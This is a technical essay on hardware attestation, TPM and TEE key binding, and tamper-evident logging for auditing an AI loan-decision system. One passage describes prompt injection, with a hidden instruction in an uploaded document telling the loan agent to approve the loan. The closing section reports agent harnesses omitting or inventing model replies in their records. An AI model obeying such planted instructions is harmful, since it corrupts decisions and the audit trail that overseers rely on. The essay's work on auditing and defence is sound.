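Many parts of a server have no attestation key. A platform certificate covers some of them. It lists the server's components, with details such as manufacturer, model and serial number, and ties the list to a root of trust such as the server's TPM. The Trusted Computing Group updated its specification for these certificates in January 2026.

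*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes a NIST project that tested ways to check whether laptops and servers from several makers still have their original parts. Dell lists a server's components after assembly, and the server's management controller generates a key that never leaves the hardware. Dell's manufacturing authority then signs a certificate containing the component list. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a tool that checks the certificate, challenges the controller to prove that it holds the key, and compares the list with the parts now present. If someone has swapped or removed a listed part in transit, the tool reports a mismatch.

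Servers also change for legitimate reasons. If a reseller adds memory, it can issue a delta certificate that records the change. Anyone may issue platform certificates, and the verifier's policy determines which issuers to trust. The bank could replace a GPU and sign the delta certificate itself. An auditor would then have to decide whether to accept the bank's word for the new part.

The comparison is weakest for parts that only report a serial number, because serial numbers are not secret and a counterfeit could copy one from a genuine part. Seagate supplied the NIST project with drives that avoid this problem by signing a challenge with their own key, much as a GPU does. An implant soldered to the board may not report its presence, and it would then be missing from both the certificate and the inventory.

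Physical protection has to cover that case. Some of the HP laptops in the project had a sensor that detects when someone removes the cover and can lock the machine. Thiergart and colleagues call for counterfeit testing, physical inspection and tamper detection as well as hardware identities. Diamond and colleagues call their system a prototype and say their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. Their results show that the tools can catch ordinary substitutions, but give little indication of how well the tools would withstand a skilled attacker with access to the board.

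### From servers to racks

Large AI models often run on many GPUs, so the verifier may have to treat a whole rack as one machine. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as the first system to extend a trusted execution environment across a rack. The links between GPUs also need protection, because model data crosses them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encryption on those links in the previous generation of GPUs.

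In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, presented the company's plans for checking the rack's GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. The difficulties they listed include inconsistent implementations, missing standards for attestation policies, and binding the parts together so that one device can't respond in place of another. The two-server relay from the bank example is harder to rule out in a rack, because an attacker could borrow reports from many more genuine devices.

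False alarms become more common as well. If each of the 108 CPUs and GPUs passed its check 99.9% of the time, independently of the rest, all 108 would pass only about 90% of the time. The Trusted Computing Group notes that AI supercomputers have almost no spare parts, so widespread failures can leave the whole system idle, and a single false result may rule out hardware worth millions. The group proposes making checks reliable enough that nearly every failure indicates a real fault.

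### Who decides that hardware is acceptable

A cloud operator's hardware policy requires more than a genuine certificate. *Attestation in the age of AI* (Trusted Computing Group, May 2026) describes a verifier that checks whether an approved vendor made the device, whether the operator observed it correctly in the supply chain, and whether it is in the expected data centre. Each check addresses a different kind of fraud. A GPU that went missing from a shipment for a week and then arrived with a valid Nvidia certificate would pass the first check but fail the second.

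The operator can answer these questions because it controls purchasing and installation, but customers mostly cannot. The group therefore suggests giving customers a smaller set of signals: that the device comes from a trusted vendor, has a matching serial number, and runs the intended software. Customers can check the vendor's certificate authority themselves. A matching serial number is meant to show that the bank's work runs on the physical machine the operator promised, but this works only if the operator has accurately reported which machine that should be.

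This arrangement is stronger when the vendor and operator are separate companies. If the bank rents an Intel server from a cloud provider, faking a report about the processor would normally require Intel's help or a stolen key. The Trusted Computing Group observes that this separation makes collusion less likely, but that the situation is less clear now that cloud providers build their own chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are AI chips of this kind.

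A provider that makes its own chip may also certify the key, publish the reference values and run the machine. It could issue a valid certificate for a key held in ordinary software, and the customer's checks would pass. The location proof that Rezabek and colleagues propose is also much less useful here, because it depends on the processor's maker and the data centre's owner vouching independently. A provider has strong commercial reasons not to cheat, but the loan auditor adopted attestation partly to avoid relying on them. The Trusted Computing Group describes a harder case, in which a state compels a provider to install compromised software. Hashes that no outsider can interpret offer no protection against this.

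Third-party certification could restore some of the separation. In June 2026 DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, announced a service with Google Cloud in which it acts as a "neutral third-party root of trust". The announcement contains no technical details, but *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a DigiCert presentation by Trzupek, describes the company as the verifier, which checks the evidence and returns a signed token. Device makers and AI vendors remain the endorsers and supply the reference values.

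If Google's service follows the same plan, it would help an auditor mainly by preventing the operator from judging its own machines. The bank or its cloud provider could not secretly change a failed check to a pass, and the auditor could verify the token with DigiCert's public key. DigiCert would still be checking a key that the manufacturer certified, so if the manufacturer had certified a counterfeit chip, the evidence would pass unless someone had separately inspected the hardware or the factory that made it.

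## Tying the log's signing key to an attested machine

A bank's loan server could pass every check on its hardware and software while the bank signs the decision log with a key on an ordinary laptop. The attestation key signs the server's evidence and the log-signing key signs the entries, so an auditor who checks the two signatures separately does not learn whether both keys are in the same machine. Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) call this a key substitution attack in their working draft for the IETF, *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*. The draft deals with certificates and encrypted connections, but a decision log has the same weakness. They propose putting the public key into the evidence, so that the hardware's signature covers the key as well as the state of the machine.

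### Creating the key inside the protected environment

On a confidential virtual machine, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the platform measures its software, including the logging program.
2. The logging program generates the log-signing key pair in protected memory.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The program hashes the public key and asks the processor for a report that contains the hash and the nonce. A SHA-256 hash and a 32-byte nonce exactly fill the 64-byte free field of a TDX report.
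5. The processor signs the report with its attestation key.
6. The program sends the verifier the report, the public key and a request that it signs with the private key.
7. The verifier checks the report's signature, certificates, measurements and nonce. It then hashes the public key, compares the result with the hash in the report, and uses the public key to check the signed request.
8. If everything matches, the verifier issues a signed result that names the public key.
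9. The program signs each log entry with the private key, and the bank files the report and the verifier's result with the log.

The signed request in step 6 proves that the program holds the private key. Without this proof, a faulty program could put someone else's public key in its report, and entries from another machine would appear to come from the attested server.

The measurements matter just as much, because a dishonest program could copy its private key to the laptop and still report the correct hash. Reddy and colleagues therefore require the attested environment to generate the key and keep it. Their format also has fields for recording whether the environment created the key and whether anyone can extract it. But the software fills in these fields too, so they can't replace checking its measurements. Someone must also have read the logging program's source code, confirmed that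 it never exports the key, and built it to obtain the expected hash.

*C8s* applies the same rule to a whole cluster. Its certificate service issues a certificate only if a machine's measurement matches a known good value, so an altered program gets none. Anyone who relies on those certificates also relies on the service, so *C8s* runs the service in a TEE and lists it among the parts users have to trust.

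A key that exists only in protected memory disappears when the virtual machine stops. The bank then has to repeat the procedure, so a year's log may contain signatures from dozens of keys, each with its own evidence. The bank could also start a second copy of the approved program on another server, which would pass the same checks with its own key. Otsuka and colleagues note that attestation makes copying an AI agent harder but doesn't prove that only one copy exists. A bound key therefore shows that an approved server made the March refusal, but not whether another approved server decided on the same application.

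Some banks keep important keys in a hardware security module, a separate hardened device that generates keys and signs on request. *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evidence about such a module and the keys inside it. A bank could use this evidence to show where its log-signing key is, but it would still have to prove which program may request signatures.

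### Using a TPM instead

A server without a TEE may still have a TPM that can generate the log-signing key. A chain of three keys then links each entry to the TPM's manufacturer:

- The manufacturer burns an endorsement key into the chip. Microsoft notes that only some TPMs come with a manufacturer's certificate for it. For the rest, a certification authority has to recognise the public key itself.
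- The TPM generates an attestation key. Because the endorsement key can only decrypt, the authority encrypts a secret to it and names the attestation key in the same message. The TPM reveals the secret only if it holds both keys, and the authority then certifies the attestation key.
- The TPM generates the log-signing key, and the attestation key signs a statement that this key is in the same chip. The attestation key can do this because it signs any statement that the TPM itself composes, including quotes and certifications of other keys.

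The statement identifies the log-signing key by its name, which is a hash of the public key, its attributes and the conditions for its use. According to Arch Linux's *tpm2_certify(1)*, the manual for the command that produces the statement, anyone who has a description of the key with the same name can rely on the values in it. The auditor can therefore confirm that the TPM created the key and will not export it. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* adds that the TPM isolates the key and resists repeated attempts to guess its password.

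In its TPM tutorial, Google compares the chip to a certification authority whose trust rests on a first key from either the manufacturer or the chip's owner. The source of that key matters to the loan auditor because, if the bank supplied it, the chain of trust ends at the bank.

Whoever creates the key can tie it to a particular software state by specifying the register values under which the TPM may sign with it. In the toy example of measured boot, a clean start left the register at 30 and an altered bootloader left it at 33, so a key tied to 30 would be unusable after the altered start. Each signature is then evidence that the server booted approved software, so the bank doesn't need a separate quote for every entry.

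A strict rule of this kind would lock the key after every kernel update. Intel publishes sample code that avoids the problem by letting an administrator sign new sets of approved register values. The sample guards a stored secret, but a TPM can apply the same rule to a signing key. The administrator could also approve the values of an altered system, so the auditor needs to know who holds the administrator's key and what that person has approved. If a bank employee holds it, the restriction protects the log from outsiders but does little to protect it from the bank.

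The registers in such a rule usually cover only the startup, so the TPM would still sign false entries for an intruder who took over a running program, as the one in February did. Including the register that records files opened later is hardly practical, since its value changes throughout the day. A confidential virtual machine keeps the key from the host, but an intruder inside the virtual machine might still reach it. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the logging program its own small virtual machine.

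### Putting the entry itself into the evidence

Sokolov binds each record directly to the hardware. The software hashes the outcome, combines the hash with a fresh nonce, and has the TPM include the result in a signed quote. One signature then covers the outcome and the register values, including one for the model.

He tried this with four cases. The verifier returned "Attested" when the registers held the expected values and the nonce was fresh. It returned "Contested" when the register held a different model value, and "Expired" when he presented an old quote under a new nonce. The check failed when he attached a forged outcome to a valid quote. However, the TPM was a software emulator, the verifier was a minimal substitute, and a tagged digest stood in for the model. The test shows that the protocol can work as designed, but gives no evidence about how well real hardware would protect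 it.

This method needs a nonce and a TPM signature for every decision, which could be a burden for a busy loan system. It also doesn't identify the program that supplied the outcome, because any software with access to the TPM could request a quote over data of its choice. The auditor still has to work out from the measurements which programs could have requested the quote.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes a related method, *AICert*, which certifies how someone trained a model. It hashes the starting model and other inputs into register 14 and the finished model into register 8, then requests a quote. The checking software can compare the fixed parts of the system with known values, but it has no known values for the inputs a particular user expected, so users have to compare those hashes themselves. Similarly, a correctly signed digest of a loan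 application is useful only if the auditor can compare it with the application the customer actually sent.

### Checking one entry back to the manufacturer

A year after the refusal, the auditor asks the bank for the log entry, the log-signing public key, the processor's report, its certificates, and the verifier's result from March. The check then runs from the entry back to the manufacturer:

1. Hash the entry and verify its signature with the log-signing public key.
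2. Hash that public key and compare the result with the hash in the processor's report. If the report contains a hash beginning 7c1e and the key's hash begins b09d, someone signed the entry with a different key.
3. Verify the report's signature with the processor's attestation public key.
4. Follow the certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root, compare the root with an independently obtained copy, and look for revoked certificates.
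5. Compare the measurements with the reference values and policy that applied in March, including the minimum firmware version.
6. Find out who examined the measured program and whether it keeps the private key to itself and signs only entries that it has produced.
7. Check the date and nonce in the verifier's signed result.
8. Confirm that the entry matches a digest that an external witness has held since March.

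Software can do nearly all of this in a moment, but step 6 requires a person to have read the program. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a similar check for audits of AI agents and conclude that once a key is bound to a valid report, its signatures could only have come from the attested code. This is true only if the code never reveals the key or signs entries for other programs, and the hash alone doesn't establish that.

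Step 7 is weak because the auditor cannot tell from the report when the exchange took place. In March, the verifier knew the report was new because the verifier had just chosen the nonce, but the auditor had no part in choosing it. In June, the bank could start the approved program again with the clock set back to March, obtain a new report and sign a replacement entry, and every signature would be genuine. The auditor therefore needs a date from someone outside the bank, either the verifier or the external witness.

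*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that even when every step succeeds, the strength of the evidence still depends on the TEE's design, on how current the reference values are, and on the vendor's attestation service. In the talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, Nvidia engineer Kaiser (2026) says that "the chain terminates in trust," and the auditor has to decide how much to believe the vendor at the end of it.

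### The weakest-link argument

These dependencies suggest a general argument about signed logs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, makes a strong version of it, claiming that without hardware attestation, a company cannot verify that its audit logs reflect what ran rather than a manipulated reconstruction. The reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

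1. The auditor believes the entry because it has a valid signature.
2. The signature is a good reason for belief only if nobody except the approved program could have used the key.
3. The auditor believes this about the key because of evidence from the component that holds it.
4. That evidence is a good reason for belief only if the component is genuine and works as its maker describes.

Therefore, the auditor's belief in the entry cannot exceed the auditor's belief in the component.

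Probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose the auditor's case for an entry has *n* links, all of which have to hold, and link *i* holds with probability *pᵢ*. Then

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)] ≤ P(all links hold) ≤ the smallest *pᵢ*

The upper bound follows because the whole chain cannot hold more often than any one of its links. For the lower bound, the chain fails only if at least one link fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. (If the sum exceeds 1, the lower bound is simply zero.) Here is an example with invented values for the March refusal:

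| Link | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Nobody forged the signature without the private key | 0.9999 |
| The private key stayed in the protected environment | 0.99 |
| The processor is genuine and its certificates are true | 0.98 |
| The approved program recorded the decision correctly | 0.90 |

The probability that the whole chain holds is between 0.8699 and 0.90. The upper bound is the smallest of the individual probabilities. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities, which are 0.0001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 and add up to 0.1301.

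If the links failed independently, the probability that they all hold would be the product of their individual probabilities, about 0.873. But a counterfeit processor might also leak the private key, so some failures probably occur together. If every leak came from a counterfeit processor, the auditor would not need to count leaks separately, and the lower bound would rise to 0.8799.

In this example the program limits the result more than the processor does. Raising the processor's probability from 0.98 to 0.999 would leave the upper bound at 0.90 and increase the lower bound only to 0.8889. Raising the program's probability from 0.90 to 0.97 would give bounds of 0.9399 and 0.97. An auditor with these estimates would do better to pay to have the logging code reviewed than to have the processor inspected.

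A chain is at most as reliable as its weakest link, and a long chain can be much less reliable than that. If each of ten links holds with probability 0.99, the probability that they all hold could be as low as 0.90. Splitting a system into many components, each with a strong certificate, can therefore leave the auditor with less confidence in the whole system than any one certificate suggests.

### Genuine hardware with misleading entries

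A log entry signed on genuine hardware can still be false or record an unsound decision. Suppose another bank system sends the loan server an income of 12,000 when the customer wrote 21,000. The server refuses the loan and signs a digest of the incorrect application. The entry accurately records the refusal, but the refusal was based on the wrong income.

A customer might also upload a document containing a hidden instruction to approve the loan. Otsuka and colleagues discuss this kind of attack, called prompt injection, and point out that a TEE runs a manipulated agent just as it runs any other. The attestation still succeeds because the code is unchanged from what the bank approved.

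Errors in the approved software are worse for the log because they can make an entry false, as the outdated version number did after the February model swap. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention an AI safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, and note that attesting the package would not have caught the fault.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also give an example of accurate but incomplete records. A provider of verification services was monitoring 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the tool's limit. Attested hardware could sign a correct digest of such a reading, but the digest would cover only the beginning of the document. They recommend that each important record state whether the reading finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded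 and why. With this information in the loan log, the auditor could see whether the model received the whole application or only its first pages.

A verified machine also doesn't show that a decision was within the system's authority. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a framework for managing the identities of AI systems, argues that verified hardware is not enough for governance and calls for evidence about an agent's capabilities as well. Sokolov reports separately, for each action, whether someone authorised it and what state the machine was in. A loan above the system's limit could be unauthorised even if a fully attested server approved it.

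### Belief that does not come from the signature

The conclusion that belief in an entry cannot exceed belief in the component is false as stated, because an entry can be true even if a link is broken. A counterfeit chip, for example, can sign a true statement. Suppose the probability that all links hold is 0.87, entries are always true when all links hold, and half of them are true otherwise. An entry is then true with probability 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.935, which is higher than the weakest link's 0.90.

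Independent evidence can raise the probability further. Suppose the applicant still has the refusal letter that the bank posted in March. An auditor who assumes the worst about broken links would start with a probability of 0.87 that the refusal took place, or odds of about 6.7 to 1. If the bank sends such letters after 95% of refusals and, by mistake, after 1% of other decisions, the letter multiplies the odds by 95, to about 636 to 1. That is a probability of more than 0.998, which is higher than the auditor's confidence in the processor that signed the record.

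The letter doesn't mention the model, however, so it doesn't help establish which version ran. Recomputing the decision or checking network records might help. Without such evidence, the auditor has only the signed entry and its attestation, and the weakest-link argument applies in full.

If the signature is the auditor's only reason to believe a claim, that reason is no more likely to be sound than the least reliable link in the signature's chain of trust. Whenever the auditor relies on the hardware to protect the key or identify the program, one of those links is that the hardware is genuine. Other evidence can raise the auditor's belief in the claim, but it does not make the signature's chain more reliable.

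### Grading evidence by who could have altered it

Auditors rarely have good estimates for these probabilities. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose a scale from 0 to 3 based on who could have altered a record without being detected.

| Grade | Kind of record | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | Changes by the system or anyone who controls it |
| 1 | A log under the provider's control | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
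| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose digests an external witness holds | Entries that the provider fabricated before adding them to the log |
| 3 | Grade 2 entries that attested software produced | Compromise of the TEE or the root of trust |

The bank's original log, with signatures but no outside digest, would get grade 1. Adding an external witness would raise it to grade 2 and reveal that the bank rewrote a refusal in June. But the February model swap would still go undetected, because each entry already contained the false version number when it reached the log. Grade 3 could expose the swap if the measurements covered the model.

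The paper's decision rule requires the witness's proofs for both grade 2 and grade 3, so an attested entry without a witness would drop to grade 1. This seems harsh, since a bank that cannot extract the key cannot edit the refusal and sign it again, but the bank could still delete the entry or run the approved program again and keep only the answer it preferred.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit's evidence the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. If the auditor relies on an attested refusal and an ordinary spreadsheet of model versions, the spreadsheet determines the grade. They also grade the auditor's independence from the organisation and how far the auditor's AI tools differ from the system under review. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's audit with attested logs would still get a 0 if the auditor checked the loan model with the same model and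 tools, because the auditor's model would tend to miss the same errors.

They justify this rule by imagining an adversary who wants an undeserved good report and can attack whichever part is weakest. The rule resembles the upper bound on a chain of probabilities, but the grades are only ordered labels. So a 2 for evidence may not represent the same strength as a 2 for the auditor's independence, and adding or multiplying the grades doesn't give an estimate of the chance of an error.

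Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule in a mathematical model of all 64 combinations of grades. Taking the minimum overstated the audit's worst-case performance in 26.6% of combinations, while taking the average overstated it in 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% but understated it more often than the minimum did. They keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest area. Because they chose the model's parameters themselves, the figures support the case against averaging but don't show how often real audits fail.

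The model's results on the value of attestation are also mixed. None of its four original types of fault required grade 3 evidence, and raising evidence from grade 2 to grade 3 did not change the results. But when Ghanem and Al-Bander considered fabrication before an entry reaches the log, every combination with evidence below grade 3 had a worst-case detection rate of zero. A witnessed log may be enough if the loan auditor is worried only about later edits, but an auditor who suspects that the bank's software invented the entries needs attestation or some other check on what ran.

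Grade 3 assumes that the root of trust is sound. Ghanem and Al-Bander state this assumption and say that the grade is the top of a bounded scale and does not guarantee that the record is true. *C8s* similarly assumes that whoever has physical access to the chips will not tamper with them. It does not trust the cloud company to run the host software, although the same company usually has physical access to the chips.

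If the server were in the bank's own building, the auditor would have to trust the bank not to attack the processor. Suppose this lowers the auditor's estimate for the processor link from 0.98 to 0.80. The lower bound from the earlier example would fall from 0.8699 to 0.6899 and the upper bound from 0.90 to 0.80, but the evidence would still get a grade of 3.

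## Keeping the log complete and in order

A log can mislead even if every entry in it is genuine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The bank's loan log could mislead in several ways even if every signature is valid. The program might not record a decision. Someone might cut off the end of the log, or restore last week's copy and continue from there. Or the bank might keep two versions and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant's auditor.

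### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to all earlier entries by hashing the chain's last value together with the new entry, as a TPM does with its registers. The latest value, called the tip, changes if someone alters the March refusal, removes it or swaps it with its neighbour. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different logs cannot share a tip unless someone can break the hash function. For logs of equal length, the proof works back from the tip to the last place where the chains differ, where two different inputs must have produced the same hash.

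*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs whose links also depended on a secret key. In each attempt, the attacker edited a middle entry, deleted it, swapped two entries, forged a link, or forged a link and adjusted the next entry to match. The checker caught all 500, but none of the attempts removed entries from the end of the log. Checking the chain alone cannot detect such a removal, because the first eight entries of a ten-entry chain also form a valid chain.

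The attacker in that test also lacked the key. The bank has its own key, so it can alter an entry, recompute every later link and sign the result. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, numbers its entries so that a checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one. But if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, a checker can detect it only by comparing the log with a copy of the chain's last hash stored elsewhere. The links in *aiAuthZ* cover digests of personal data, not the data itself, so a bank could erase an old applicant's details and still verify the chain.

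### Keys that the machine erases

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey) proposes that a logging machine change its key after every entry. The machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only key 501 and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so the intruder can delete earlier entries but cannot forge replacements. The scheme does not protect later entries, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

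Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two weaknesses in this scheme. While a log is still open, the trusted computer does not know how long it should be, so an intruder can cut off the entries that recorded the break-in. The intruder can also edit recent entries and recompute the chain. Suppose the trusted computer last received a copy at entry 400, the break-in came at entry 500, and an auditor reads the log at entry 520. The intruder can change entries 401 to 499 and put a valid code on entry 520. If only the last code is checked, the auditor will accept the log. The older codes expose the change only once the trusted computer has the entries and checks every code.

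Ma and Tsudik's remedy combines all the signatures so far into one and erases the separate ones, so an intruder cannot remove the last few entries from the combined signature. But checking one refusal then requires checking the whole log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a high-speed design that encrypts its authentication codes to prevent the same attack.

All of these schemes guard against an intruder who gains access after logging has begun. The loan auditor is worried about the bank, which had access from the start. If the bank kept a copy of the starting key, it could derive every later key and rewrite the whole log. The schemes therefore help the auditor only if the bank never had that key, for instance because an attested program generated it in protected memory.

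### Old copies and counters

A TEE protects a program only while the program is running. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that once the power is off, someone can replace the saved state with an older version, and the program cannot detect the change. A bank that wanted to erase Thursday's decisions could switch off the server, restore Wednesday's log and start the approved program again. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) proves that, without further assumptions, secret keys alone cannot stop an intruder who has seen earlier states of a log from restoring one of them.

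The usual remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains that the program raises the counter and seals the new value with its saved state as a version number. If Wednesday's state has the number 4,200 and the counter is at 4,350, the program can detect that the state is old and refuse to continue.

According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in TPMs and some Intel processors are slow and allow only a limited number of writes. A busy loan system might therefore raise the counter only once per batch of decisions, which leaves the newest batch unprotected. The counter also stays behind when a virtual machine moves to another server, unless the software transfers its value. The auditor still needs attestation, because the counter check is reliable only if the program making it is.

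Copying data to other machines is an alternative. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes software that intercepts each disk write and replicates it, so that a confidential virtual machine can repair its disk if someone reverts it to an earlier state. This suits a customer who distrusts a cloud host. If the bank runs all the machines, it could restore old copies on all of them, so replication would give the auditor little protection.

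### Merkle trees

To check one March entry against the tip of a chain, an auditor needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree shortens the check. The program hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. For six entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₆, the tree is:

- *a* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *b* = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), *c* = *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆)
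- *d* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*)
- root = *H*(*d* ‖ *c*)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the bank supplies *h*₄, *a* and *c*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*₃, computes *b*, *d* and the root, and compares the result with the signed root. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the proof takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 entries.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends an earlier one. If the auditor kept *d*, the root when the log had four entries, the bank needs to supply only *c*. The auditor hashes *d* and *c* together. If the result is today's root, the first four entries are still present, unchanged and in the same order. This check exposes a log that has lost its latest entries or been replaced with an older copy, provided the auditor's old root covered the missing entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident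 Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, defines an honest logger by its ability to give both kinds of proof. The best-known application is the public logging of website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies this logging so that anyone can audit the logs.

The bank can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain, so a consistency proof is useful only if someone outside the bank's control has kept an old root. Zhang's own system keeps a Merkle log of what AI agents do on a personal computer, and its threat model excludes an owner with full control of the machine.

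### External witnesses

An external witness keeps those roots. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness countersigns a log's latest digest after checking that it is consistent with the earlier one. Suppose the bank splits its log at entry 900, with the refusal in one branch and an approval in the other. An honest witness that has signed one branch will not sign the other, so two auditors who both require that witness's signature will see the same branch.

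Using several witnesses protects against one that is dishonest or offline. If auditors require signatures from three out of five witnesses, the bank could show two versions of the log only if at least one witness signed both, because any two groups of three share at least one member.

According to a post on the mailing list for Sigsum, an open-source log of this kind, a countersignature proves only that nobody has presented a second version of the log to that witness. A second version could still exist. A new witness's first signature is weaker still, because the witness has no earlier digest for comparison. If auditors each pick a different witness, the countersignatures don't protect them against two versions.

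A witness that stores only digests cannot restore a deleted entry. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can detect deletion but never prevent it, and that prevention requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

### A digest every 60 seconds

Say the bank sends the witness a digest at 10:00:00 and another at 10:01:00. The loan system refuses the applicant at 10:00:20, and an intruder takes over the logging program at 10:00:40. Just before the second digest, the following changes would cause no mismatch later:

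| Entries written | The bank, if it holds the log-signing key | The bank, if only an attested program holds the key | The intruder, if the program erases old keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00:00 | None | None | None |
| 10:00:00 to 10:00:40 | Alter, add, drop or reorder | Cut off the latest entries, or restore an older copy and run the program again | Cut off the latest entries |
| After 10:00:40 | Alter, add, drop or reorder | Cut off the latest entries, or restore an older copy and run the program again | Write anything |

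An entry can be replaced without contradicting the witness for up to 60 seconds, plus any delay in delivering the digest. If the log receives two entries a second, about 120 can still be replaced just before each digest. After 10:01:00, the bank cannot replace the refusal without contradicting the witness, but the same is true of any false entry from the past minute.

After cutting the log back, the intruder would need an erased key to write the next entry, so the log has to appear to stop there. A crash can innocently explain this, so an auditor should look closely at any crash in which the log lost its last few entries.

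Schneier and Kelsey suggest matching the interval to how often someone is likely to break in. If that is once a minute, the machine should send out its entries once or twice a minute. This works for outside intruders, but a dishonest operator is present all the time, so the auditor needs to consider how quickly the bank could find out that it dislikes a decision. A manager would rarely react to a refusal within a minute, but a program could do so in milliseconds. Shorter intervals leave less time for tampering, and a February 2024 plan on the Sigsum mailing list was to collect countersignatures every 5 to 10 seconds.

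### Acting before the record is safe

The loan system must also either release a refusal immediately or wait until its record is in permanent storage. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) shows that it cannot both answer without waiting and guarantee that the record is kept. If the power fails after the system releases the refusal but before it writes the record, no evidence of the decision remains, and no queue or signature can prevent this.

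Beshane's prototype checks a request against a policy, gives the record the next sequence number, appends it to a file and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record has reached storage. In the two synchronised modes, the program waits until the operating system confirms the write. In buffered mode, it does not wait, and the receipt marks the record as not durable. If a write fails, the program stops instead of skipping a number. After a restart, it discards only a half-written final record and rejects a log with a gap in its numbering.

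Beshane measured each mode on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered signed record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Extra threads did not increase the synchronised rate, because records have to be handled one at a time to stay in order. The delay grew from about 4 ms with one thread to 32 ms with eight.

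For a loan system, waiting is the obvious choice, because 240 decisions a second is more than 20 million a day and no applicant will notice a 16 ms delay. Waiting also makes sense for most actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, but a harmless database lookup could reasonably go ahead on a buffered record. These figures come from one computer running one simple text-matching policy with no network, so a real service might be much slower. Beshane built this version after the released prototype of an earlier one failed to reproduce its published performance claims, so a bank has good reason to repeat the measurements.

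Storing the log safely on the bank's own disk does not protect it from the bank. The prototype can seal 100,000 records into a signed Merkle tree in 97 ms, but according to Beshane, its protection does not cover restored old copies or forked logs. The signer can also leave records out before sealing the tree. Waiting for a witness as well would add seconds, which is acceptable for a refusal letter but not for a card payment.

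Storing the record first can also leave an entry for a letter that was never sent, if the machine fails before sending it. Abak's separate records of a decision and its execution would show this.

The bank can also give the receipt to the applicant, who can later demand the matching entry. The bank could still delete the refusal, but the applicant would hold signed proof that it had existed.

### Entries that nobody wrote

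Zhao proves that none of these methods can expose a decision that the program never recorded and for which nobody has a receipt. Suppose a loan system makes 900 decisions in March, all within policy, and logs every one. If it also made one decision that broke the policy and left it out of the log, the signed entries, the chain and the witnessed digests would be identical. Any rule that uses only these records has to return the same verdict in both cases, so it can never safely conclude that every decision complied.

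The proof assumes that the bank may omit entries but never invents them. It also shows that one well-documented violation is enough to refute the bank's claim, while supporting the claim takes an independent record in which any violation would have appeared. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder, and some may never reach it.

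In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on agent harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and call tools for it. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also found unplanned omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that rejects a reply containing several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

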